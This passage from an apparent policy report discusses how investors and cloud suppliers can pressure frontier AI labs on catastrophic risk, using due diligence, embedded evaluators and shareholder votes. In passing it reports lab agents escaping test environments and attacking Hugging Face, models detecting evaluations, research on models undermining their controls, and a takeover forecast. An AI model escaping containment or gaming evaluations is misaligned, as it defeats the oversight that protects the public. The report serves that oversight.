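Monitoring can fail. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, more than three months before it disclosed them. A financier that waits for a lab's published reports may therefore learn about a problem months late, and could ask the lab to notify it within a fixed number of days.

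### Can financiers judge technical safety?

One objection to such due diligence is that bankers and fund managers don't understand AI models well enough to judge whether they are safe. They might send labs a questionnaire, file the answers, and reassure the public without reducing the danger. Even the labs have difficulty judging their own models. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic tells investors it cannot guarantee that it will correctly judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

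Financiers can hire outside experts to assess catastrophic AI risk. The United Nations guide says this may be reasonable and is sometimes necessary, but warns that a company that hands over too much of the work is less likely to change its own decisions in response to the findings. Before lending for a dam or power station, banks often hire engineers to review the design, which they can check against long-established standards. AI evaluators are still developing their standards, and they depend on the lab for access to the model.

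Labs may give evaluators more access in future. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, even if the rest of the industry does not. An investor could ask whether these evaluators can see unreleased models and whether they can publish their findings without the lab's permission.

Investors can ask many useful questions without technical knowledge. They can ask whether a lab set its danger thresholds before or after seeing the test results, who has the authority to stop a release, whether that person has ever used it, and whether the lab has kept its earlier promises. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risk Anthropic describes is "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". Financiers already judge how companies govern themselves. Anthropic's independent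 trust, which elects a majority of the board, is an obvious subject for such questions. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

These questions are better for identifying a careless lab than for measuring the danger, since a well-run lab could still build a model it does not understand. Financiers can therefore take only limited comfort from good answers, but that does not excuse them from asking.

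### Acting on the answers

If the answers reveal a serious weakness, the OECD suggests that the company and its business partner agree on a corrective action plan with deadlines and measurable results. After the July incidents, for example, a cloud provider could have asked a lab to fix the isolation of its test agents before the next large training run and to have an outside evaluator confirm the fix. Investors can raise concerns directly with the lab and include harm to people in their investment analysis. The OECD thinks early-stage investors are often well placed to do this because they help shape a young company's plans.

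Some of the most useful changes a financier can make may be to its own contracts. The OECD suggests that a developer unsure it can train a safe model at the planned scale should consider a smaller or weaker one first, and that it should stop development and deployment when severe harm is imminent. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, and the company warns that slow growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default (NDTV Profit). It would therefore still owe its suppliers during a safety pause, even if its revenue fell.

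A supplier could reduce the financial pressure on a lab by letting it postpone payments during a pause that an independent evaluator had recommended. Lenders could agree not to treat such a pause as a default. Either concession would cost the supplier or lender something. The evaluator's recommendation matters because a lab might be tempted to call a commercial delay a safety pause.

### Tracking and telling outsiders

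A company should track whether its measures reduce the risk, and the OECD recommends periodic checks that business partners have done what they promised. Useful indicators would be how many of the promised outside evaluations took place, how long the lab took to discover and report each incident, and how often it released a model before finishing the planned tests. The number of letters an investor has sent a lab is a poor indicator of safety. A low number of recorded incidents is hard to interpret because better monitoring can raise it.

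The financier should also report publicly on its own due diligence, including the risks it considered most serious, how it ranked them and what it did about them. A pension fund could report how many labs it questioned, which topics they declined to discuss and what changed afterwards, without publishing confidential test results. The OECD allows companies to withhold information for commercial or security reasons. Security is a particularly good reason here, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them.

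### Preparing for remedy

The OECD's examples of remedy include compensation, apologies, medical care and shutting down the AI system. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a suitable remedy might be to pay for the repairs and have an independent party check that the agents can no longer get out.

Before putting in money, an investor can ask whether the lab is insured against harm to outsiders, how much it could pay, and where people who don't use its products can complain. The answers are more useful for an intrusion or a privacy leak than for a catastrophe, because in a catastrophe the lab might not survive to pay and many of the victims would be dead.

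## What can investors and suppliers do when an AI lab does not reduce its risks?

Remedy would come too late for most victims of an AI catastrophe, so investors and suppliers have to use their influence beforehand. If an investor has questioned a lab and agreed a corrective plan with it, but the lab misses the deadlines, the commentary to Principle 19 of the UNGPs covers what the investor should do next.

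### The decision under Principle 19

An investor or supplier should use whatever leverage it has over the lab, try to gain more if that is not enough, and consider ending the relationship if both fail. The United Nations commentary also advises companies to rely more on independent experts in more complex situations, and this advice would apply to almost any serious dispute about an AI model's safety.

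The decision is harder if the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it gives the company something essential to its business that it cannot reasonably get elsewhere. This definition suits a company that buys from the party doing the harm, such as a software firm that has built its product on one lab's model. Investors would struggle to meet it because they can put their money elsewhere, even if they earn less. A lab is mainly a customer of its cloud provider, and losing a large customer is expensive but doesn't deprive the provider of an essential product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a slightly better argument because they also resell Claude, although they sell other models too.

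A company can't wait indefinitely for change, even when the relationship is crucial. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see change before it decides whether to leave. This rule is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk, because the commentary is about abuse that a company can see continuing or stopping. A lab's funders see only warning signs, such as escaped test agents or broken safety commitments, so they need to decide in advance which signs will make them act.

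### Forms of leverage

| Form of leverage | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A cloud provider requires a lab to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours | Existing contracts may not allow it |
| Conditions on new money or computing | An investor releases its next instalment only after outside evaluators have started work | A lab with plenty of cash can refuse |
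| Board contact | A pension fund asks to meet the board's safety committee after an incident | Directors can listen and do nothing |
| Joint action | Several investors ask every lab for the same safety information | Competition law limits what they can agree |
| Votes | A shareholder votes against a director who ignored a safety warning | Founders may control most of the votes |
| Work with regulators | A chipmaker supports a law that requires outside evaluation of all frontier labs | Legislation is slow |
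| Suspension | A cloud provider stops supplying new training capacity but keeps existing services running | The lab may have other suppliers |
| Exit | A bank declines to renew a loan and publishes its reasons | The bank loses its influence |

In its AI guidance, the OECD suggests that investors coordinate with each other, sign public pledges and, where necessary, file shareholder resolutions. If other methods fail, they can vote against directors or sell their shares "if compatible with mandates", a condition most index funds cannot meet. An investor that sells because a company failed to do due diligence can announce the reason. For suppliers, the OECD suggests linking long-term contracts and future orders to a partner's conduct.

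The OECD gives one example of joint action with a measurable result. Since 2022 a coalition of investors has approached 44 technology companies that had published no principles for their use of AI, and 14 more companies had published principles by 2023. Publishing principles requires little of a company, so this is only weak evidence that investors could persuade a lab to delay a profitable model.

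Regulators can require things that a single investor cannot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American legislation should include outside evaluators who work inside the labs. Funders could support such a law so that a lab that accepted evaluators would not have to worry about rivals that refused them. States can also use existing law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

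### How much control do investors have?

Outside shareholders have little voting power over Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares together. The seven co-founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside shareholders have similarly little voting power over Alphabet, Google DeepMind's owner, because its founders hold a majority of the votes.

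The independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board does not answer to shareholders either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, exempt from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace them. Investors can write about safety concerns to the board's safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

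These arrangements also protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to move faster. An investor worried about catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer weak shareholders to a board that has to satisfy the least patient of them, but that investor then has to rely on the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that Anthropic will not slow its research unless the rest of the industry does too.

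Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting ordinary shareholders' rights. Amazon has described its converted notes in its accounts as non-voting preferred stock. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seats or board observers. Amazon and Google's leverage comes mainly from their contracts, including funding conditions such as Google's revenue targets, and they could make funding conditional on safety in the same way.

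Microsoft has more influence over OpenAI, but doesn't control it. Microsoft is a large shareholder, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence but not control. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

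Microsoft had already influenced OpenAI without a vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, Microsoft's offer weakened a board whose purpose was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. A funder's leverage can therefore make a lab less cautious as well as more cautious.

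### Computing and competition law

Labs cannot train frontier models without computing power, but a lab with several suppliers can survive losing one. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, so a refusal by one of them would probably delay its plans without ending them. Suppliers also depend on labs for revenue. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. A company that holds shares in a lab and also sells it computing power has two ways to apply pressure, but using both would reduce its sales and the value of its shares.

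Competition law is a more serious obstacle when suppliers act together. The OECD warns about it for nearly every form of joint pressure it recommends. Google competes with Anthropic, so if Google cut off Anthropic's computing for safety reasons, regulators might suspect that it wanted to hurt a rival. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to cut off Anthropic, the agreement might be an illegal boycott, whatever their motives.

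Labs have a similar problem when they try to agree to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his plan as requiring an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the resulting rules would protect established labs from new competitors.

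The cartel objection is strongest against an agreement on how fast labs may improve their models, because such an agreement limits what labs can sell. It is weaker against a common standard for outside evaluation, although the costs of evaluation would burden small labs more. Investors and suppliers can reduce the legal risk if an independent body writes the standard and each investor or supplier decides for itself whether to demand it.

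### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A supplier can stop a service that it believes is doing harm without ending its whole relationship with the customer. In 2025, Microsoft disabled services for one Israeli intelligence unit, on the principle that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

The suspension's effect on Palestinians is much less certain. The Guardian, whose reporting had prompted Microsoft's review, reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the newspaper's August article. Its sources said that the unit planned to store them in Amazon's cloud. If they were right, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

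A cloud provider would find it harder to suspend a lab. Microsoft could point to a use that it had publicly ruled out, but a lab that trains a dangerous model may have broken no rule in its computing contract, because it bought the computing to train models. The provider needs a contract that defines a safety breach and allows suspension if one occurs.

### Outside evaluators as a condition of finance

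Investors are more likely to succeed with a demand that labs have already partly accepted. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

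More than 100 researchers and others soon signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the lab, with no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. The lab should use several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
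4. The lab should not retaliate against them, and their funding should not depend on pleasing it.
5. Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar work.

An investor could copy these conditions into a funding agreement. The agreement would have to be specific, because the labs' first arrangements fall short of the conditions in several ways. Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This seems to conflict with the condition on independence.

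In October Anthropic also began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its results (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). This looks closer to the letter's conditions because METR is a non-profit. However, Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before while the relationship develops (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

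OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

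Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

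In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An investor could treat repeated refusals as a warning sign.

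Evaluators can report a danger but cannot stop a release. The AI Evaluator Forum describes them as a complement to other oversight. An investor should therefore agree with the lab on what will happen if evaluators report a danger. For example, the investor could withhold the next instalment of funding until the evaluators confirm that the lab has fixed the problem.

### A worked escalation

In the following example, a cloud provider owns a few shares in an imaginary lab and is negotiating a new computing order with it. The dates are illustrative.

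| Date in 2027 | Trigger | The provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | No outside evaluator can examine the lab's unreleased models | Writes to the board's safety committee, proposes the five conditions and asks for a reply within four weeks |
| 8 February | The lab refuses or sets no starting date | Makes the new order conditional on a signed agreement with evaluators, and offers to postpone payments during any pause they recommend |
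| 31 March | The lab still has no evaluators, or has denied them important access | Warns the lab that it may suspend supply, raises the problem with regulators and plans to vote against the responsible directors |
| 30 April | The lab has not fixed the problem, or begins training a larger model despite an unresolved warning | Suspends new training capacity but keeps existing services, security and safety testing running |
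| 30 June | The lab offers no credible plan | Begins an orderly exit and publishes its reasons |

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI should end around mid-March if it began when Apollo announced it. The provider could then use what Apollo learned to judge, before the March deadline, what access is realistic. The provider should remove each measure once the lab meets its condition, or the lab will have little reason to cooperate.

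A serious incident should let the provider skip steps. If evaluators report that a model has escaped its test environment and the lab carries on training it, the provider should suspend new capacity immediately. The OECD accepts that severity alone can justify ending a business relationship, even if the company has not first tried to change its partner's behaviour.

Ending a contract worth billions of dollars in less than six months may be reasonable. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a more capable group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means by some time between March and September 2027. His forecast may well be wrong, but a funder that takes it seriously cannot spend several years exchanging letters with the lab.

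The plan works only if the lab believes that the provider would carry it out. The provider would lose revenue by suspending supply, and its managers might keep deciding that the trigger had not quite occurred. It could ask an independent panel to decide whether the trigger has occurred. The provider would also need a contractual right to suspend supply, because otherwise the plan could affect only new orders.

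### Staying or leaving

Banks have often failed to show that staying with a client helps the people it harms. *Actions speak louder* (Greep and Brightwell, 2021), a study for BankTrack, examined 90 occasions on which campaigners had contacted banks about specific human-rights allegations. The banks replied 69 times. Only six replies gave details of action by the bank or of its engagement with the client, and none showed that the bank had monitored the results. The campaigners chose the cases, and some banks may have done more than they disclosed, since banks often cite client confidentiality. But under the UNGPs, a funder that stays should be able to demonstrate its efforts to reduce the harm, and most of these banks did not.

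An investor that sells its shares on a stock exchange takes no money from the company, and the buyer may care less about safety. Refusing to provide new money affects the company more directly, but one bank's refusal would hardly matter to a lab with as much cash as Anthropic.

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting them in a theoretical model. In the model, voting produces the socially best result if most investors care even slightly about others, while selling generally does not. But this result depends on shareholders being able to outvote management, which Anthropic's shareholders cannot do.

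The worry that a less careful funder or supplier will replace one that leaves is reasonable, but any funder can use it to excuse staying in any circumstances. It is weakest for suppliers that a lab cannot easily replace. If a departing funder publishes specific reasons for leaving, its successor will find it difficult to argue that it could not have known about the risk. Confidentiality agreements may prevent this, so before investing, a funder should negotiate the right to explain its departure.

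The OECD acknowledges that ending a business relationship may sometimes be impossible, because only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI or manufacture semiconductors and other businesses depend on them for essential supplies. It also says that the effects of disengagement in AI need more research. This reasoning applies much more to a cloud provider that needs Nvidia's chips than to a bank, which can stop lending to a lab without losing any essential supply. A company that cannot leave should report the problem internally, keep monitoring it and reconsider when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed.

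A company that leaves should plan for the people its departure could hurt. If a cloud provider cut off a lab overnight, hospitals and businesses could lose access to the lab's models. The lab might have to interrupt its safety monitoring, and its models might be easier to steal while it moved them to another provider. The cloud provider should give notice, consult the people affected and protect the models until the move is complete. An investor selling a private stake can sometimes choose the buyer, and could require it to accept the same conditions on outside evaluators.

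## What have pension funds and other shareholders asked technology companies to do about AI?

Most large shareholders publish what they expect of technology companies, meet managers in private, and file or support proposals for a vote at the annual meeting. They do not sell their shares or make new investment conditional on safety.

### Written expectations

NBIM, which runs Norway's oil fund, first published its view on AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief executive and chief governance officer, say boards should be accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to let auditors or regulators verify this. They also ask for effective human oversight and control, regular independent audits, and additional controls on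 any system that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society.

The last request could cover catastrophic AI risk, but the harms Norway's wealth fund names are mostly privacy violations, discrimination and misinformation. The fund expects companies to build on the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines, although it had once argued that the Guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders like itself. It sets no deadlines or penalties. A year later, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more and that boards had to become more competent on AI (Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024)). The fund then owned shares in almost 9,000 companies, so most of them will hear from it only through documents like the one containing these requests.

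The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, gives its members similar advice. Abrams, who heads its work on human rights, suggests that investors find out which AI systems a company uses, who on the board oversees them, how managers learn of problems, and whether human-rights due diligence covers workers and communities. He cites an analysis of more than 3,000 American listed companies in which only about 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI. His list would help a fund question a bank or a retailer, but it leaves out two questions for a frontier lab: what its models can do and whether it can contain them.

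SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that deals with companies on behalf of investors, published a more detailed briefing in 2026, Makinde and Lee's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It suggests asking companies about outside audits, ways for people to report harm, and lobbying on AI laws. The lobbying question is a good one to ask a lab, since a company can publish a strict safety policy while opposing any law that would enforce it.

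Some of SHARE's private conversations have led software companies, none of which develops frontier models, to change their documents. Open Text and Lightspeed, both Canadian, added AI risks to the duties of their board committees, and three software companies strengthened their human-rights commitments on AI.

### The investor coalition

The largest joint effort is a coalition that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental issues, set up in 2022. It started with 32 investors and by November 2025 had 64, which together managed $11.3 trillion.

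The OECD's example of joint action, in which 14 more companies had published AI principles by 2023, comes from this coalition. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* counts the 14 out of the 100 companies in the alliance's first assessment, not out of the 44 that investors had approached. Only one of the 100 had published principles for the first time between the 2020 and 2021 assessments, so the pace then rose sharply. The alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) gives the increase as 15 and reports that 19 of the 44 companies approached had published their first principles within a year and a half.

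Some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had started or hastened their decision to publish AI principles. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU was writing its AI Act, so many companies would probably have published something anyway. For the group as a whole, the alliance claims only a correlation between the pressure and publication, and it describes principles as a "safe" thing to disclose.

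The coalition has since asked for more, including human-rights impact assessments of AI. Progress has slowed, with nine companies publishing their first AI principles in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024 (World Benchmarking Alliance). In a webinar presentation, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) reported that 38% of major technology companies publish AI principles and that none disclose the results of their human-rights impact assessments.

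The companies that matter most to frontier AI have been the hardest to engage. By November 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded to the coalition in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Microsoft was the only one of the world's five largest technology companies to engage actively, while Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia had shown no recent interest. Some companies argued that finished AI systems were not central to their business, even where they made the chips those systems ran on. The OECD and OHCHR reject this argument against downstream responsibility.

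### Proposals and votes

Shareholders who get no answer can put a proposal to the annual meeting. Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related proposals at American and Canadian companies in 2024 and 2025. Human rights was the most common theme, with 14 proposals. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, reports that the number of AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

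In December 2023, an early shareholder proposal for a Microsoft report on AI-generated misinformation won 21% of votes (Fortune (2024)). The table lists the main proposals since then. Its "outside votes" figures are estimates that exclude the founders' special shares.

| Company and date | Lead proponent | Request | Votes in favour | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | AFL-CIO, a union federation | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Opposed |
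| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | Annual report on AI misinformation | 53.6% of outside votes | Opposed |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Annual report on AI misinformation | 45.7% of outside votes | Opposed |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | SHARE | Human-rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3%; 37.7% of outside votes | Opposed |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A group of 60 shareholders | Report on whether its human-rights due diligence works, including when customers misuse AI and cloud services | Over 26% | Opposes the same request at the December 2026 meeting |
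| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | Climate-minded investors | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy demand | 18.4%, 7.4% and 6.9% | Existing climate reports are enough |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2%; 37.6% of outside votes | Existing frameworks provide comprehensive oversight |
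| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity, a Canadian investment manager | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | 9.3%; 28.6% of outside votes | Its AI principles already reduce the risk |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | SHARE, for a church pension plan | Add AI to the audit committee's written duties | 3.7%; 11.5% of outside votes | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee |

The table does not include Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. Glass Lewis names Apple, IBM, Block, Shopify and Tesla among the other technology companies that received AI proposals, but does not name Nvidia.

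Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Part of the fall may reflect weaker or more eccentric proposals, since the number of proposals rose. But support for the near-identical climate request at Amazon also fell, from 20.1% to 18.4%, so shareholders may have become slightly less supportive too.

### Counting around the founders

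Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. These make up 6.9% of the company's shares and carry 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders can only estimate how other shareholders voted.

The usual estimate of support among outside shareholders assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. In 2026 shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the training-data proposal, 1.51 billion of them (12.2%) in favour. Removing the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves 4.01 billion, which puts outside support at 37.6%. This is an upper limit, because outside support was lower if some Class B holders did not vote or supported the proposal.

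Some technology companies have shares that carry extra votes, which affects how their results compare. Microsoft and Apple have no such shares, so the 26% vote at Microsoft in 2025 reflects support in proportion to share ownership. Alphabet's 14.3% vote for a human-rights assessment that year probably reflects more support among ordinary shareholders than Microsoft's result. At Meta, where the founder controls about 61% of the votes, a proposal for a misinformation report failed in 2024 even though most outside votes backed it. A 2026 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote also failed, despite support from an estimated 96% of outside votes.

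### Catastrophic risk on the ballot

None of the proposals in the table concerns loss of control or mass deaths, and neither Glass Lewis nor Makinde and Lee mention any that did. The closest is Vancity's proposal at Alphabet, which quotes a reviewer's warning about "disinformation on a catastrophic scale" from Google's video generator (Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*). Open MIC, an advocacy group, also ran an article headlined *'Existential Risks'*, but it too was about proposals on misinformation.

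The training-data proposal asked Alphabet to assess risks to "public welfare" as well as to its finances (PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*). "Public welfare" could include a catastrophe, but the request covered only the unethical or improper use of outside data, so a company could answer it fully without discussing whether its models might escape human control.

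The Microsoft proposal is the most useful template for shareholder requests to suppliers. Its 56 filers, who hold more than $300 million of shares, almost four times the 2025 group's holding, want to know whether the company's checks catch customers, such as militaries, who use its cloud to abuse human rights (Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026)). A slightly reworded request could cover a frontier lab that trains dangerous models on Microsoft's servers. Shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026.

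### The rules on proposals

American shareholders have been able to file these proposals cheaply because of Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule requires a company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends out before the annual meeting. A company that wanted to leave one out could ask SEC staff to confirm in a "no-action" letter that they would not object.

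In November 2025 the SEC staff largely stopped answering companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming season. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Amazon's case shows how the staff's review had limited exclusions. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, proponents withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Some shareholders at other companies challenged exclusions in court instead, which costs far more than a letter to the staff.

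In August 2026 SEC staff stopped answering altogether (National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026)). On 16 September the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argued that Congress never gave it the power to decide what belongs on a company's ballot, which is a matter for state law and the company's own constitution (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026)). The legal argument is serious, and the change would not ban shareholder proposals. But unless state law or the company's documents required their inclusion, proponents would generally have to distribute their own voting materials (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026)), which a congregation of nuns probably couldn't afford, though a large fund could.

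The SEC also wants to end the notices of exempt solicitation that shareholders use to publish their arguments before a vote (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026). The Microsoft filers used one in October. Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC decides (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026), but other companies don't have to do the same.

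Investors also face political pressure. In November 2024 Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the fund managers had used climate campaigns to restrict coal production. In February 2025 SEC staff advised that an investor with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to file short ownership reports if it made its support for directors depend on the company adopting a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies. Norway's parliament suspended the oil fund's ethical exclusions in November 2025, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force it to sell its largest technology holdings.

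The pressure has mostly concerned climate and the Middle East, and AI divides investors somewhat differently. At Alphabet in 2026, a conservative group filed the AI proposal that received the most votes, and an investment firm that also objected to water use filed the one that received the fewest. A request about AI catastrophe might draw support from both sides, though nobody has tested this.

### What the proposals achieved

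No proposal in the table passed, and American shareholder proposals are usually advisory. Shareholders made their gains by negotiating with companies before a vote. The AFL-CIO withdrew transparency proposals at Disney and Comcast in 2024 after reaching agreements with both.

Alphabet created a board committee for risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it when opposing SHARE's request. The analysis of Alphabet's 2026 meeting counts that request as the only proposal that influenced the company, but SHARE (2026) complained in May that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI risks. If SHARE regards the change as a step backwards, it is hard to credit its proposal with a success. Microsoft's most concrete change was suspending services to an Israeli military unit, which it did after a newspaper investigation and before the 2025 vote.

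Most proponents ask for a report because securities rules and large investors favour such requests. Rule 14a-8 allows a company to exclude a proposal about its ordinary business, and a company would probably object on that ground to a demand to delay a particular model. Large funds also dislike instructing managers. Glass Lewis found that investors were reluctant to override a board unless the proponent had identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and it cites the 3.7% vote for SHARE's oversight request as an example. Requests for reports can also get little support, and the 2026 request for a report on AI's water use at Alphabet got 1.5%.

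Shareholders also have a practical reason to ask for disclosure, since they often know too little to say what a company should change. A fund could ask Alphabet to report how often Google DeepMind's agents have left their test environments and who has the authority to stop a training run. That would fit the established form for shareholder requests, and a bad answer would justify a stronger request the following year.

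### What labs tell public investors

By autumn 2026, some in the investment world had commented on that summer's incidents, mostly about money. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to keep growing (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). The Microsoft filers' October statement was about military customers, not escaped agents.

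Anthropic's prospectus discusses catastrophic AI risk more fully than any earlier document addressed to shareholders. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, so a few specific admissions matter more than the filing's length.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). It adds that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that may go unnoticed until after release. Investors would most like to rely on test results, but the first warning gives them reason to ask how the lab dealt with the possibility that a model detected the test.

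The filing gives less detail about money. According to the Hindustan Times, the draft that circulated in September described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns but gave no figure for it. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. On Mowshowitz's reading of the public version, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves its successors, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors are therefore backing a development that the risk section describes as hard to evaluate.

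OpenAI has not published a comparable document because it filed confidentially in June and has postponed its listing. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled the delay amid growing safety risks.

Anthropic's new shareholders will not be able to use these admissions quickly. Under the current rule, someone who buys at the listing would have to hold at least $25,000 of shares for a year before filing a proposal, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. Any proposal would also have to pass despite the founders' special share.

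## Do venture capital and other private investors check AI companies for human-rights harm?

Private investors usually finance an AI lab for years before it lists its shares. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies with money from clients such as pension funds, endowments and state funds, and hope to sell those stakes at a profit when the company lists or is acquired. They negotiate in private, so most of what outsiders know about their human-rights checks comes from surveys.

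### What the surveys found

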